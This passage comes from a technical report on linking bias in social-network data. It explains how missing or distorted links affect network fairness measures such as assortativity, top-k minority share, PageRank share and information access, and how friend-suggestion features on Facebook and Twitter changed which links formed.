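# Linking bias in social-network datasets and its effect on network-based fairness measures

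## What a network dataset records, and what "linking bias" means

Linking bias is a systematic difference between the relationships a social-network dataset records and the relationships researchers take it to represent. Researchers build these datasets from friend lists, follows, messages and survey answers, then use them to determine who is central, how separated two groups are, or whether an algorithm that uses the network treats both groups alike. If a dataset omits some kinds of relationship more often than others, these results shift too, and collecting more data of the same kind does not correct them.

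Companies and public bodies already rely on such data. *Social Data* (Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues, 2019), a review of problems in research on digital traces, mentions inferences about prices, health and employability, and a growing use in policy. A health agency that spreads its advice through the best-connected people in a town could overlook a minority whose friendships are mostly missing from the dataset, and it could not detect the omission from the data alone.

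### Nodes, links and groups

A network consists of nodes and links. In a social network, each node represents a person or an account, and each link represents a tie between two of them. The researcher decides what kind of tie the links represent. *Social Network Analysis for Social Neuroscientists* (Baek, Porter and Parkinson, 2019) gives examples such as friendship, trust, physical encounters, exchanged e-mails and similar voting records.

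Links can have a direction. If Ana names Ben as a friend, the link runs from Ana to Ben, and Ben may not name Ana in return. Twitter follows also have a direction, but Facebook friendships don't, because both people must agree to them. A researcher can remove the direction, for instance by linking two people only if each says they like the other. Links can also have weights, such as the number of messages two people exchanged. A researcher can discard the weights by setting a minimum number of messages for a link to count. Each of these choices changes the network even though the people in it behave the same way.

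The degree of a node is the number of links it has. A network of $n$ people can be written as an adjacency matrix $A$, a table with $n$ rows and $n$ columns in which $A_{ij}=1$ if persons $i$ and $j$ have a link and $A_{ij}=0$ otherwise. For undirected links, the degree of person $i$ is the sum of row $i$, $d_i=\sum_j A_{ij}$.

Fairness questions concern groups of nodes that share an attribute such as gender, age or ethnicity. "Minority" means the smaller group and "majority" the larger, whatever their social standing. Homophily is the tendency of people to link to others in their own group, and heterophily is the opposite. The cross-group share, the fraction of all links that join people from different groups, is a simple indicator of either. Suppose the minority makes up 30% of a large town. If everyone were equally likely to befriend everyone else, the cross-group share would be about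 $2\times0.3\times0.7=42\%$. A share well below that indicates homophily, at least in the recorded network.

### The underlying network and the observed network

The people someone is close to, the accounts on their friend list, and the people they actually write to overlap but differ greatly. Dunbar (2016), in *Do online social media cut through the constraints that limit the size…*, surveyed 2,000 British adults who regularly used social media. They had 155 Facebook friends on average and considered 27.6% of them genuine friends. Asked more directly, they reported 13.6 close friends and 4.1 people they would turn to in a crisis. Participants in a later experiment, *It's not what you do, it's the way that you do it*, had 415 Facebook friends on average and considered 27% of them genuine. They put their offline circle at 27 people.

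Wilson, Boe and colleagues (2009), in *User Interactions in Social Networks and their Implications*, collected more than 10 million Facebook profiles and found that users often had no interaction with up to half of their friends. They counted only Wall posts (public messages on a profile page) and photo comments, so users may well have exchanged private messages with some of those friends.

In Dunbar's figures, 27.6% of 155 is about 43 people, three times the number of close friends the same respondents reported when asked for a count. Multiplying averages gives only a rough estimate, but much of the gap probably comes from the question, because "real friends" has no single meaning. The underlying network therefore has to be defined by a study's purpose, as the set of real relationships the study is meant to describe. A study of emotional support and a study of how rumours travel have different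 underlying networks, and the same friend list can be a tolerable record of the second and a poor record of the first.

The observed network consists of the nodes and links recorded in the dataset. The textbook chapter *Awful errors and how to amend them* separates missing nodes, missing links, spurious nodes (such as a second account for the same person) and spurious links. It also distinguishes missing data from measured absence, which matters a good deal for platform data. If a researcher asks two people whether they know each other and both say no, the absence of a link is a finding. But two accounts without a link may belong to strangers or to sisters who never connected on the site.

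Shen, MacDonald and Kolaczyk (2025), in *Minority Representation in Network Rankings*, put the omission half of this into a formula. They call the underlying network $A$ and the observed one $Y$, and let each real link vanish from the record with a probability that depends on the groups of its two ends:

$$P(Y_{ij}=0 \mid A_{ij}=1)=\beta_{c_i c_j},$$

where $c_i$ is the group of person $i$. The retention probability, the chance that a real link between two people in the dataset gets recorded, is then $1-\beta$. If $\beta$ is the same for every pair of groups, the record is thinner than reality but the cross-group share stays the same on average. The trouble starts when $\beta$ differs between pairs of groups. Spurious links have no place in this model, which is a real limitation for friend lists as long as those in the surveys above.

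### The original definition

Later surveys trace the term "linking bias" to Olteanu and colleagues, who class it as a behavioural bias, meaning a systematic distortion in what users do across platforms, contexts or datasets. It appears as "differences in the attributes of networks" that researchers derive from users' connections, interactions or activity. These attributes include how dense the network is, how many steps separate two people, and how central a person is. Olteanu and colleagues use "bias" mainly in its statistical sense, which does not imply unfairness. They also stress that bias is relative, because nobody has the complete truth and in practice researchers judge a dataset by comparing it with another.

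They describe three kinds of manifestation. In the first, the shape of a network and the behaviour and perceptions of its members influence each other. They cite work that found younger people better connected than older ones, and work on how homophily leads people to misjudge how common a trait is. One such misjudgement is the majority illusion, in which a few high-degree people share a rare trait and most others may therefore see it in the majority of their friends. *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (2026) reports that the fraction of people under the illusion can reach 60 to 80% when high-degree people tend to have the trait. The same review measures each person's impression by dividing the fraction of minority members among their neighbours by the fraction in the whole network, so a score of 1 means an accurate impression. In a group of ten with one smoker, where the other nine know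 only the smoker, each of the nine scores $1/0.1=10$.

In another form of linking bias, links based on behaviour differ from links based on declared connections. Olteanu and colleagues cite Facebook data from Wilson and colleagues, in which the friendship network was much denser than the interaction network. In the remaining form, ties on a platform depend on factors outside it. Two users are less likely to be linked the farther apart they live, and relationships that began offline affect who connects online.

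Olteanu and colleagues add that sampling and the definition of a link can worsen these problems, because both change the properties a researcher measures, including how central each person appears.

The definition of linking bias is broad because it requires only a difference, without specifying between what. It covers the gap between friend lists and interactions, which is a measurement problem. It also covers the illusion of the nine people who see a smoker everywhere, which would appear even in a perfect dataset.

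### How the term drifted

Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*, tightened the wording, saying that linking bias arises when network attributes differ from and "misrepresent the true behavior of the users". Under this definition, a record can be wrong about how users really behave. Their examples fit it: networks that look different when users' activity is considered along with their links, interactions that differ from friendship links, and sampling that changes network measures. NIST, the US standards institute, put almost the same sentence in the glossary of its 2022 publication on bias in AI. Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal (2024), in *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models*, give perhaps the plainest illustration, in which a platform's most active users look like the centre of social life, while people with busy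 offline lives and few online connections look marginal.

The term took on a different meaning among researchers who work on graph neural networks (GNNs), models that predict something about a node from its own features and those of its neighbours. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) keeps the "misrepresent" definition but gives different examples. One is that young people are more closely connected than older people, which could be a plain fact about the world. Another is that models make more false predictions about low-degree nodes, which is an error of the model. Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs*, cite that survey but attribute linking bias to nodes' intrinsic preferences about whom to connect with, as when people of similar age befriend each other, which is homophily.

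Homophily, the tendency to link within one's own group, matters because a graph neural network (GNN) blends each node's features with those of its neighbours. People who mostly link within their group therefore end up with similar representations, and the model's predictions become correlated with group membership. Other papers use related terms for the same concern. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* (2026) uses "structural bias" for differences in groups' positions in the network. *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution* (2026) defines "empirical bias" as the proportion of observed interactions that stay within groups. By that measure, a perfectly accurate record of interactions in a segregated school would count as heavily biased.

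A dataset can show few cross-group friendships because the society is homophilous or because the record is incomplete. For example, a dataset of the earlier town with a 30% minority might show a cross-group share of 20% for either reason. In one version of the town, 800 of 1,000 friendships run within groups and 200 run across, and the dataset records them all. In another, people mix freely, so 580 friendships run within groups and 420 across, but the dataset records all of the 580 and only 145 of the 420, and $145/725$ is also 20%. Better data collection would change only the second dataset. If an engineer "debiases" both by adding cross-group links until the share reaches 42%, the second becomes closer to the town's real friendships, but the first gains friendships that don't exist. There may be good reasons to add them, such as stopping a loan model from reproducing segregation, but that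 is a decision about fairness and doesn't correct a measurement error.

Dunbar found that younger adults had more Facebook friends than older ones, with an average of 282 among those aged 18 to 24. But the number of close friends hardly varied with age, and earlier research on offline networks had found that younger people tend to have smaller networks than older adults. Facebook friend counts may therefore make young people look better connected than older adults when the reverse is true of their offline friendships.

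The observed network alone cannot show whether friendships between groups are rare or are often missing from the record. If two people from different groups befriend each other with probability $q$ and the record retains such a friendship with probability $r$, the data reveal only the product $qr$. Shen and colleagues show that the same problem arises in two standard families of random networks. Removing links at group-dependent rates yields another network of the same family, so its structure does not reveal the losses. Judging whether a ranking is fair therefore requires an assumption, and they consider two common ones from earlier work on fairness. Under "what you see is what you get", observed scores reflect people's true importance, and a ranking by those scores is fair. Under "we're all equal", a ranking is unfair whenever a group's share of the top places differs from its share of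 the population. People who make the first assumption will overlook linking bias, while those who make the second may see it where none exists.

From here on, this report uses "linking bias" in the measurement sense, to mean the systematic difference between a network built from records and the relationships it is taken to represent. It does not use the term for homophily.

### Where the distortion enters

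A friendship has to pass four points before it becomes a link in a dataset, and groups can fare differently at each.

1. Ties form on a platform. People choose whether to join and whom to add, and the platform's suggestions steer them. Olteanu and colleagues cite findings that men and city dwellers were over-represented on Twitter and women on Pinterest. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tested five link-recommendation algorithms on directed networks with two groups, and four of them reduced the visibility of the minority more often than that of the majority. Visibility here meant presence in the top 10% by PageRank, a score that is high for nodes to which other high-scoring nodes link. If a study concerns only the platform itself, these ties are the underlying network and nothing has gone wrong yet.

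2. Researchers decide which records count as links. A friend-list entry, a mutual follow and a minimum of five messages produce three different networks from the same people.

3. Researchers collect some people and miss others. Wilson and colleagues reached 56% of the users in the 22 regional Facebook networks they crawled, mainly because the rest had restrictive privacy settings or no chain of friends leading to them. After they dropped links to people whose profiles they could not see, 43% of the links they had observed remained. The chance that a person of a given group appears in the dataset at all is that group's coverage.

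4. Links between collected people go missing at rates that depend on group. This would happen if, say, members of one group hid their friend lists more often, or talked to outsiders through a channel that the researchers did not collect.

Small losses at each point compound. Suppose a cross-group friendship is 10% less likely than a within-group one to get through each of the four points. The freely mixing town starts with 420 cross-group friendships for every 580 within groups. After all four points, about $420\times0.9^4\approx276$ remain for every 580 within groups, and the cross-group share falls from 42% to 32%. Biases at different points can also run in opposite directions and partly cancel, so an observed share close to the real one does not prove that each point was unbiased.

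## How fairness and inequality are measured on a network

The cross-group share is the simplest of several figures that researchers compute from a recorded network, and errors in the record distort some of these figures more than others. Most are tests of group fairness. *FairSNA* (Saxena, Fletcher and Pechenizkiy, 2022) defines group fairness in network analysis as treating communities equally whatever their size or protected attribute, and individual fairness as treating similar people alike. Under proportionality, the usual benchmark, a group with 20% of the people should have about 20% of whatever the measure counts, such as links, top places in a ranking or early access to news. These tests require knowing who belongs to which group, but profiles on social platforms often lack gender or location.

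In an invented example, a network has 100 people, 80 in group A and 20 in group B, with 900 undirected friendships. Of these, 600 join two members of A, 200 join a member of A to a member of B, and 100 join two members of B. The record includes every friendship, so every figure computed from it is accurate. If the 900 friendships were placed at random, regardless of group, about 574 would be expected within A, 291 between the groups and 35 within B.

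### Mean degree and mixing

A within-group link adds to the degree of two members, and a cross-group link adds to the degree of one member of each group. With $L_{AA}$, $L_{AB}$ and $L_{BB}$ for the three link counts and $n_A$, $n_B$ for the group sizes, the mean degrees are

$$\bar d_A=\frac{2L_{AA}+L_{AB}}{n_A}=\frac{1400}{80}=17.5,\qquad \bar d_B=\frac{2L_{BB}+L_{AB}}{n_B}=\frac{400}{20}=20.$$

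Karimi, Oliveira and Strohmaier (2022), in *Minorities in networks and algorithms*, use a group's average degree as a proxy for its visibility. By that measure, the minority in the constructed network is slightly more visible than the majority. *Group mixing drives inequality in face-to-face gatherings* (2021) found that the smaller group also tended to have more connections in one of its school datasets and one of its conference datasets. The more familiar outcome is that the minority has fewer connections. Time at a conference is limited, so a majority member who spends a coffee break with another majority member has fewer breaks left for the minority. In a model of such gatherings, Karimi and colleagues found that the majority's mixing explained most of the variation in inequality, and that the minority could reduce inequality only slightly by changing its own mixing.

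Mean degree does not depend on whom the links lead to, so researchers use other measures for claims about segregation. The cross-group share is $L_{AB}/L$, where $L$ is the total number of links. Here it is $200/900=22.2\%$, compared with about 32% if links formed without regard to group. *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* (2025) gives homophily a leading role in its account of how social life shapes economic inequality, and splits it into exposure (people befriend those around them, who are often similar) and choice among the people they meet. The cross-group share does not separate exposure from choice.

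It also depends heavily on group sizes, as does the closely related E-I index. This index is the number of cross-group links minus the number of within-group links, divided by the total. The constructed network scores $-0.56$. Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025), who list 16 measures of homophily in *Homophily in Complex Networks*, warn that a score of 0 on this index does not mean random mixing. With an 80/20 split, for example, links that ignore group would score about $-0.35$.

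The assortativity coefficient $r$ is a common remedy. It compares the fraction of links within groups with the fraction one would expect if people kept their degrees but linked without regard to group. *On the relationship between set-based and network-based measures of gender homophily* (2016) writes it out for two groups, counting every link once in each direction:

$$r=\frac{e_{AA}+e_{BB}-a_A^2-a_B^2}{1-a_A^2-a_B^2}.$$

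Here $e_{AA}$ is the fraction of these directed links that run from A to A, and $a_A$ is the fraction that start in A. The constructed network has $e_{AA}=0.667$, $e_{BB}=0.111$, $a_A=0.778$ and $a_B=0.222$, so $r=0.36$. If $r=1$, all links stay within groups, and if $r=0$, links have no tendency to stay within groups or to cross between them.

The value of $r$ shrinks as the minority gets smaller, even if people's linking preferences stay the same. Karimi and Oliveira (2022) showed this in *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks*, using random networks in which the chance of a link is proportional to $h$ for two people in the same group and to $1-h$ for two people in different groups. At $h=0.8$, their formula gives $r=0.6$ for equal groups, 0.44 for a 20% minority and 0.16 for a 5% minority. They propose an adjusted version that divides each $e_{ij}$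 by the product of the two groups' population shares, rescales the results to sum to 1, and applies the same formula. The adjusted version gives 0.40 for the constructed network.

The adjustment changes conclusions about real data. On the coding platform GitHub, where women were 6% of the network, the adjusted value was 0.15, while $r$ was 0.04, which looks like no gender pattern. Among computer scientists who wrote papers together, the adjusted value fell from 0.16 in 1980 to 0.14 in 2010. Women's share of that network grew from 11% to 21% over the same period, and $r$ rose from 0.06 to 0.10, which looks like increasing segregation. The adjusted measure needs correct group sizes as well as correct links.

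A single number also hides differences between the groups. Karimi and Oliveira show that $r$ is zero in their model when the minority is strongly homophilic ($h=0.8$) and the majority is equally heterophilic ($h=0.2$). Coleman's index avoids this by scoring each group separately. It is the fraction of a group's links that stay inside the group, minus the group's population share, divided by the largest possible value of that difference. In the constructed network, 86% of A's links and 50% of B's stay inside, so the index is $(0.857-0.8)/0.2=0.29$ for A and $(0.5-0.2)/0.8=0.38$ for B.

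The mixing odds ratio uses only the three link counts:

$$\frac{4\,L_{AA}\,L_{BB}}{L_{AB}^2}=\frac{4\times600\times100}{200^2}=6.$$

An A member's friendships go to A and B in the ratio 6 to 1, and a B member's go in the ratio 1 to 1. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 6. The factor 4 is there because a within-group link has both ends in the group, so each of the two within-group counts doubles. *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities* (2024) doubles them for the same reason. The ratio is 1 when links ignore group, apart from a small correction in small groups. If group B doubled in size and everyone kept the same linking habits, $L_{BB}$ would quadruple, $L_{AB}$ would double, and the ratio would still be 6. For the computer scientists, Karimi and Oliveira's link counts give 1.9 in 1980 and 1.8 in 2010, in agreement with the adjusted assortativity.

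Other studies compute an odds ratio over pairs of people. In the constructed network, 700 of the 3,350 same-group pairs and 200 of the 1,600 mixed pairs have a link, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.8 rather than 6. Saxena and colleagues note that people without links can distort the pairwise version. Such people have no effect on the version that uses link counts.

### Rankings, and why a minority can rank low in a perfect record

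When a company invites its best-connected customers to a trial, or a health agency recruits popular residents, the average matters less than the top of the list. The top-k minority share is

$$R_k=\frac{\text{number of minority members among the } k \text{ highest-ranked nodes}}{k}.$$

Shen and colleagues compute the minority's share of the $k$ best-connected people for every $k$ from 1 to $n$, and call representation proportional only if the expected share equals the minority's population share at every $k$. This measure depends on how links are spread among individuals, so the three link counts do not determine it. If the links in the constructed network fall at random within each of the three categories, about four of the ten best-connected people come from group B, twice its population share, although its lead in mean degree is only 14%.

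The amplification grows with the size of the network. In the same kind of random network, the gap between two groups' mean degrees grows in proportion to $n$, while the spread of individual degrees around their group's mean grows only in proportion to $\sqrt n$. Shen and colleagues prove that once the difference in link probabilities is large enough relative to $1/\sqrt n$, the minority's share of the top places tends to 1 if the minority has the higher mean degree and to 0 if the majority does.

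Real networks usually have hubs, people with far more links than the average, and Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018) built a model that produces them. In *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, nodes arrive one at a time and each links to $m$ nodes already present. A newcomer $j$ chooses node $i$ with probability

$$P(j\to i)=\frac{d_i\,h_{ij}}{\sum_{l} d_l\,h_{lj}}.$$

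Here $d_i$ is the degree of $i$ at that moment, and $h_{ij}$ equals $h$ if $i$ and $j$ share a group and $1-h$ if they don't. At $h=0$, people link only across groups; at 0.5, they ignore group; and at 1, they link only within their group. The factor $d_i$ represents preferential attachment, the tendency of newcomers to link to nodes that already have many links. At $h=0.8$, a minority newcomer is as likely to choose a majority member with 40 links ($0.2\times40=8$) as a minority member with 10 ($0.8\times10=8$).

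With a 20% minority and $h=0$, the minority holds half of all link ends, because every link has one end in each group. Its share falls to 20% at $h=0.5$ and drops below that as homophily rises. Minority members fare worst around $h=0.8$, where majority newcomers mostly avoid them and minority newcomers still often choose majority hubs because the hubs are so popular. Solving the model's growth equations at $h=0.8$ gives the minority about 16% of link ends, roughly 10% of the places in the top tenth by degree, and roughly 5% in the top hundredth. At $h=1$ the groups no longer compete for newcomers, so the minority's share returns to 20% and its disadvantage disappears.

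Karimi and colleagues then looked at four real networks. In a Brazilian network of sexual contacts, with links only between sex workers and clients, sex workers made up 40% of the nodes and were over-represented among the top-ranked ones. The minority on a dating site with mostly cross-group links was also over-represented at the top. In a mildly homophilic network of scientific co-authors, women were slightly under-represented at the top, and in a strongly homophilic network of physics citations, papers from the smaller field were heavily under-represented. The model reproduced most of these rankings, which is decent evidence that it captures an important mechanism, though it assumes that members of a group are equally sociable and equally homophilic. The model predicts a ranking penalty for group B in the constructed network, but the group avoids it because its members have more friends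 in total. Karimi and colleagues also find that a minority can climb the ranking by forming more links.

The simulated minority ranks low although the simulated network contains every link that exists. This is a true disparity, and whether it is unjust is a further question. For a recording error, Shen and colleagues use a condition on scores. Let $T$ be a person's true score and $S$ the recorded one. The record is skewed between groups if, for some values $s$ and $t$,

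$$P(S=s\mid T=t,\ \text{group }A)\neq P(S=s\mid T=t,\ \text{group }B),$$

which means that people with the same true score tend to get different recorded scores depending on their group. Either problem can occur without the other, and they can cancel. If a dataset lost enough of group B's links to cut its share of the top ten from 40% to 20%, the ranking would pass a proportionality test because of the error.

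### PageRank share

Degree gives every link equal value. PageRank favours links from high-scoring people and can use the direction of links. Imagine a walker who follows a random outgoing link with probability 0.85 at each step and otherwise jumps to a random person. A person's score $\pi(i)$ is the long-run fraction of steps the walker spends there, which satisfies

$$\pi^\top=(1-\alpha)\,\pi^\top P+\alpha v^\top,$$

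where $\alpha=0.15$ is the chance of a jump, $P$ holds the probabilities of moving along each link and $v$ those of landing on each person after a jump. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Edge Rewiring Strategies for Enhancing PageRank Fairness*, add up the scores of a disadvantaged group and regard a network as unfair to it if the sum falls below a threshold, by default the group's population share.

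For the constructed network, suppose every member of A has one seventh of their links to B and every member of B has half. Group B's share then solves

$$\pi_B=0.15\times0.2+0.85\left(\frac{1-\pi_B}{7}+\frac{\pi_B}{2}\right),$$

which gives 21.7%, just above its 20% of the population. Without the jumps it would be 22.2%, the group's share of all link ends.

A proportional share for each group is compatible with vast differences between individuals. Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2022) therefore measure the two separately in *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms*. For inequality between individuals they use the Gini coefficient of the scores,

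$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar x},$$

which is 0 when everyone has the same score and approaches 1 when one person has everything. For groups, they subtract the minority's population share from its share of the top $k$%, and average the difference over all values of $k$. They count an average within 0.05 of zero as fair.

They ran PageRank on simulated directed networks. When new nodes chose their links only by popularity, the Gini coefficient was about 0.5 and both groups were represented in proportion to their size. Adding homophily raised the coefficient to between 0.7 and 0.9 and often pushed one group well below its population share. The majority's homophily had the largest effect on group representation. A minority under-represented in the top 5% usually remained so up to about the top 80%, so a longer shortlist helped little. They acknowledge that, in the average over $k$,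 over-representation at some cut-offs can cancel under-representation at others.

### Access to information

Claims that one group hears of jobs or health advice later than another depend on entire paths through the network. Liu, Zehmakan and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Fairness in Information Access within Social Networks*, measure access by resistance distance. They treat each link as a one-ohm resistor and take the electrical resistance $\mathcal R_{uv}$ between two people as their distance. If Ana knows Ben and Ben knows Carla, the distance from Ana to Carla is 2. If Ana and Carla also know each other, it falls to $2/3$, because information can take either route. A group's access score is

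$$I_S=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{v\in S}\sum_{u}\mathcal R_{uv},$$

where a low value means good access, and unfairness is the disadvantaged group's score minus the advantaged group's. Adding a link can never increase a resistance distance. A record that omits links therefore makes people look as far apart as they really are or farther, and omitting the only bridge between two clusters makes the distance infinite.

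Another approach simulates the spread of news. Karimi and colleagues started it from one random person in networks of 2,000 nodes, with a 20% chance of passing along each link. Once $h$ reached about 0.9, news took far longer to cross between the groups, and at $h=1$ it never did. Yet the minority's degree ranking is perfectly proportional at $h=1$. Because the same network can be fair by one measure and unfair by another, calling a network "fair" means little without specifying the measure.

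*Effects of higher-order interactions and homophily on information access inequality* (Laber, Dies and colleagues, 2025) also takes timing into account. Its "acquisition fairness" is the fraction of the minority that has heard the news, divided by the fraction of everyone that has. If 50 of the 100 people in the constructed network have heard it, including 8 of the 20 in group B, acquisition fairness is $0.4/0.5=0.8$, a disadvantage for B. "Diffusion fairness" compares how fast news spreads when it starts in each group. A third measure ranks people by when they heard and computes how far apart the two groups' ranks are, but not which group is ahead. The simulations include group chats as well as links between two people. Homophilic groups, combined with a preference for telling one's own side, produced unequal access, but even a modest number of mixed groups of another size reduced the inequality.

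### What the measures need from the record

| Measure | What the record must get right | Constructed network | Links that ignore group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean degree, A and B | Link ends per group, group sizes | 17.5 and 20 | 18 and 18 |
| Cross-group share | Cross-group and total links | 22.2% | 32% |
| Assortativity $r$ | The three link counts | 0.36 | about 0 |
| Adjusted $r$ | The three link counts, group sizes | 0.40 | about 0 |
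| Mixing odds ratio | The three link counts | 6 | about 1 |
| B's share of the top 10 | Degrees of individuals, above all the best connected | about 40% if links fall at random within categories | 20% |
| B's PageRank share | All links, and their direction where they have one | 21.7% if members of a group mix alike | 20% |
| Gap in access | All paths between people | depends on the full pattern of links | about 0 |

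Recent papers use all of the more demanding measures and mostly take the network as given. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, for example, tests link recommendation using a PageRank ranking. In several of its simulated settings, the algorithms changed the minority's presence in the top 10% less when the minority was larger. The two papers by Liu's group, one on PageRank and one on resistance distance, look for the links that would most help a disadvantaged group if replaced or added, in networks of up to several million nodes. If the data omit existing friendships, some of the links proposed as new may already exist.

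Charpentier (2025), in *Perceived Fairness in Networks*, proposes a measure that is even more sensitive to individual links. A person perceives a loan decision, for example, as fair if their outcome is at least as good as the average among their neighbours. A rejected applicant therefore perceives unfairness if even one neighbour got a loan. If the dataset omits the applicant's only link to such a neighbour, the measure counts the applicant as satisfied. Two groups can differ on this measure even when a lender accepts both at the same rate, so a researcher who finds such a gap has to ask whether it comes from the friendships themselves or from how the dataset recorded them.

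Shen and colleagues are an exception among the recent work, since their analysis of the top-k minority share allows for missing links.

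## Online ties compared with relationships offline

The links on a social platform differ from its users' relationships before a researcher collects any data, because some people never join, the site limits and suggests links, and old links stay until someone deletes them.

### Who joins and whom they list

In *Sampling Bias in LinkedIn*, Zhang and Vucetic (2016) studied who is missing from LinkedIn, using a sample of 1,989 people who had graduated from a large public university between 2002 and 2014 in one of seven science and technology subjects. In the summer of 2015, they searched the web for each person's LinkedIn profile. They found profiles for 40% of the graduates, ranging from 30% in biochemistry to 51% in information science. Grades and year of graduation made little difference.

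Gender made little difference overall (40% of men and 38% of women had LinkedIn profiles), but the gap reversed between subjects. In biology, 36% of women and 26% of men had a profile, while in information science 39% of women and 55% of men did. With seven subjects to compare, the biology gap could be chance, but the information science gap probably isn't (p = 0.005). The search method might explain part of it, since women who change their surname are harder to find, although Zhang and Vucetic repeated failed searches for women with the surname left out. If the gap is real, a LinkedIn network of information science graduates would miss a larger share of women than of men, and a still larger share of ties between women, because a link needs both people on the platform.

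Members also differ in how much they use a platform. *The Structure of U.S. College Networks on Facebook* (2020) cites earlier findings that more active Facebook users have more Facebook friends.

Each site's rules also affect how many links a user can have. Facebook caps friends at 5,000, so no friend list can grow as large as a celebrity's following on X (formerly Twitter). *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) reports choice experiments in which 19,923 US users put more value on strong ties on Facebook and Instagram, and on weak ties on LinkedIn and X. A LinkedIn link is therefore probably weaker evidence of friendship than a Facebook link, though it may be better evidence of who hears about a job.

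Offline friendships can fade without anyone deciding to end them, but a Facebook link lasts until one of the two people removes it. Friend lists therefore accumulate former classmates and colleagues, which helps explain why Dunbar's respondents considered only about a quarter of their Facebook friends genuine.

### Friend suggestions

Facebook introduced "People You May Know", a list of suggested friends, on 26 March 2008. Malik and Pfeffer (2016), in *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data*, estimated its effect from dated friendships in Facebook's New Orleans network. They fitted one curve to the daily number of new links before the launch and another to the daily number after it, and took the gap between the curves at the launch date as the effect. Users had been adding about 314 links a day, and Malik and Pfeffer estimated that the feature added another 201 to 319, an increase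 of about 64% to 102%, depending on how heavily they smoothed the curves.

It also changed which links formed. A new link closes one triangle for each friend the two people already share. Each new link had closed about 6 triangles on average, and that number jumped by 3.85, or 64%.

The data collectors reached about 52% of the network's users, and 41% of the records have no date. The method also cannot separate the feature's effect from the effects of anything else that changed on the same day. But when Malik and Pfeffer tested every other date for a break in the triangle figures, they found one only from two days before the launch to four days after it, which makes a coincidence unlikely.

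Some of the added links probably recorded friendships that already existed. In an earlier analysis of the same data, which Malik and Pfeffer cite, 60% of the increase consisted of links between people who could have linked more than six months earlier. The suggestions made the record more complete if these people were old schoolmates who had not yet linked, but added spurious links if they were friends of friends who barely knew each other. The dates do not show which was the case for a given pair.

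Su, Sharma and Goel (2016), in *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, studied a similar launch at Twitter, where Sharma worked. Twitter rolled out "Who to Follow" over about a week from 30 July 2010. Users added 7.7 million links a day in the four weeks before the rollout and 9.5 million a day in the four weeks after, an increase of about 22%. New followers per day rose most for accounts with 100,000 or more followers, by about 50%, compared with roughly 15% for accounts with fewer than 10,000.

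The mechanism is less obvious than it looks. Twitter mostly suggested friends of friends. In a simplified version, the algorithm picks at random someone you follow, and then at random someone that person follows. Su and colleagues prove that in a random network with given follower counts, the chance that it suggests account $j$ is approximately

$$\Pr(j)\approx\frac{d_j^{\text{in}}}{|E|},$$

where $d_j^{\text{in}}$ is the number of followers $j$ has and $|E|$ is the number of links in the network. An account with twice the followers gets twice the suggestions, which by itself would raise every account's followers by the same percentage. But popular accounts were growing more slowly to begin with. Accounts with over a million followers grew by about 0.1% a day, and those with 100 to 1,000 followers by about 0.3%. If suggestions add 0.05% a day to both, the daily growth of the large accounts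 rises by half and that of the small ones by a sixth. People were also more than three times as likely as average to accept a suggestion when it was for one of the most popular accounts.

The share of new links that closed at least one triangle rose from 72% to 75%, and the share that the other person eventually returned fell from 38% to 36%. These are short-run changes, and Su and colleagues note that people might have formed some of the links later anyway. But there is little doubt that the effect on individuals is large, since *Recommendation systems on social networks* (Su, 2018) also describes a randomised experiment in which Who to Follow drastically changed users' networks.

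In the simulations of *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023), friend-of-friend suggestions first made degrees more equal and later made them substantially more unequal. The effects persisted after the suggestions stopped, partly because suggested links influence which links people form on their own. Deleting the suggested links from a dataset would therefore probably not recover the network that would have existed without them.

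The effect of friend suggestions on fairness measures depends mostly on whether they join people across groups, and that depends on how the site ranks them. In the network constructed earlier, half of the friendships of group B, the minority, stay inside the group. If suggestions come from a random two-step walk, about 68% of the walks from a member of B end in group A ($\tfrac12\times\tfrac67+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12$), so the suggestions cross groups more often than B's existing friendships do. The site might instead suggest the people with the most friends in common. If links fall at random within each category, two unlinked members of B share about 6 friends on average, while a member of B and a member of A share about 3. Most of the top suggestions for a member of B would then come from B, and accepting them would deepen the segregation in the data. Su and colleagues mention both kinds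 of ranking as common options. An outside researcher usually doesn't know which one a platform used, or when it changed.

### Economic connectedness

Economic connectedness, the most influential inequality measure built on Facebook friendships, describes how many better-off friends poorer people have. Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022) published it in *Social capital I* for every US county and ZIP code with enough data. They use Facebook links as a stand-in for real friendships, so differences between the two matter for their results.

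They start by ranking people by socioeconomic status (SES) and calling the top half "high-SES" and the bottom half "low-SES". For a community $c$,

$$EC_c=\frac{1}{N_{Lc}}\sum_{i\in L\cap c}\frac{f_i}{0.5},$$

where $L\cap c$ is the set of low-SES people in the community, $N_{Lc}$ is their number, and $f_i$ is the fraction of person $i$'s friends who have high SES. The friends can live anywhere in the United States. A value of 1 means that half of low-SES people's friends have high SES on average, and 0 means none do.

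The sample consists of US users aged 25 to 44 who had been active in the previous 30 days and had a known ZIP code and at least 100 Facebook friends in the country. It includes 72.2 million people, or 84% of the age group, with nearly 21 billion friendships. Links to anyone outside the sample, such as an older colleague or a friend with only 80 Facebook friends, are excluded.

Chetty and colleagues had no data on individual incomes, so they started with users who had let Facebook store their location history and looked up the median household income of each person's census block group, an area of about 1,500 people. They then trained a machine-learning model to predict that figure from 22 variables available for everyone, including age, college, ZIP code, phone price and use of Facebook on the web, and ranked everyone by predicted income within their year of birth. They left information about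 people's friends out of the model because errors shared between friends would have made the network look more segregated than it is.

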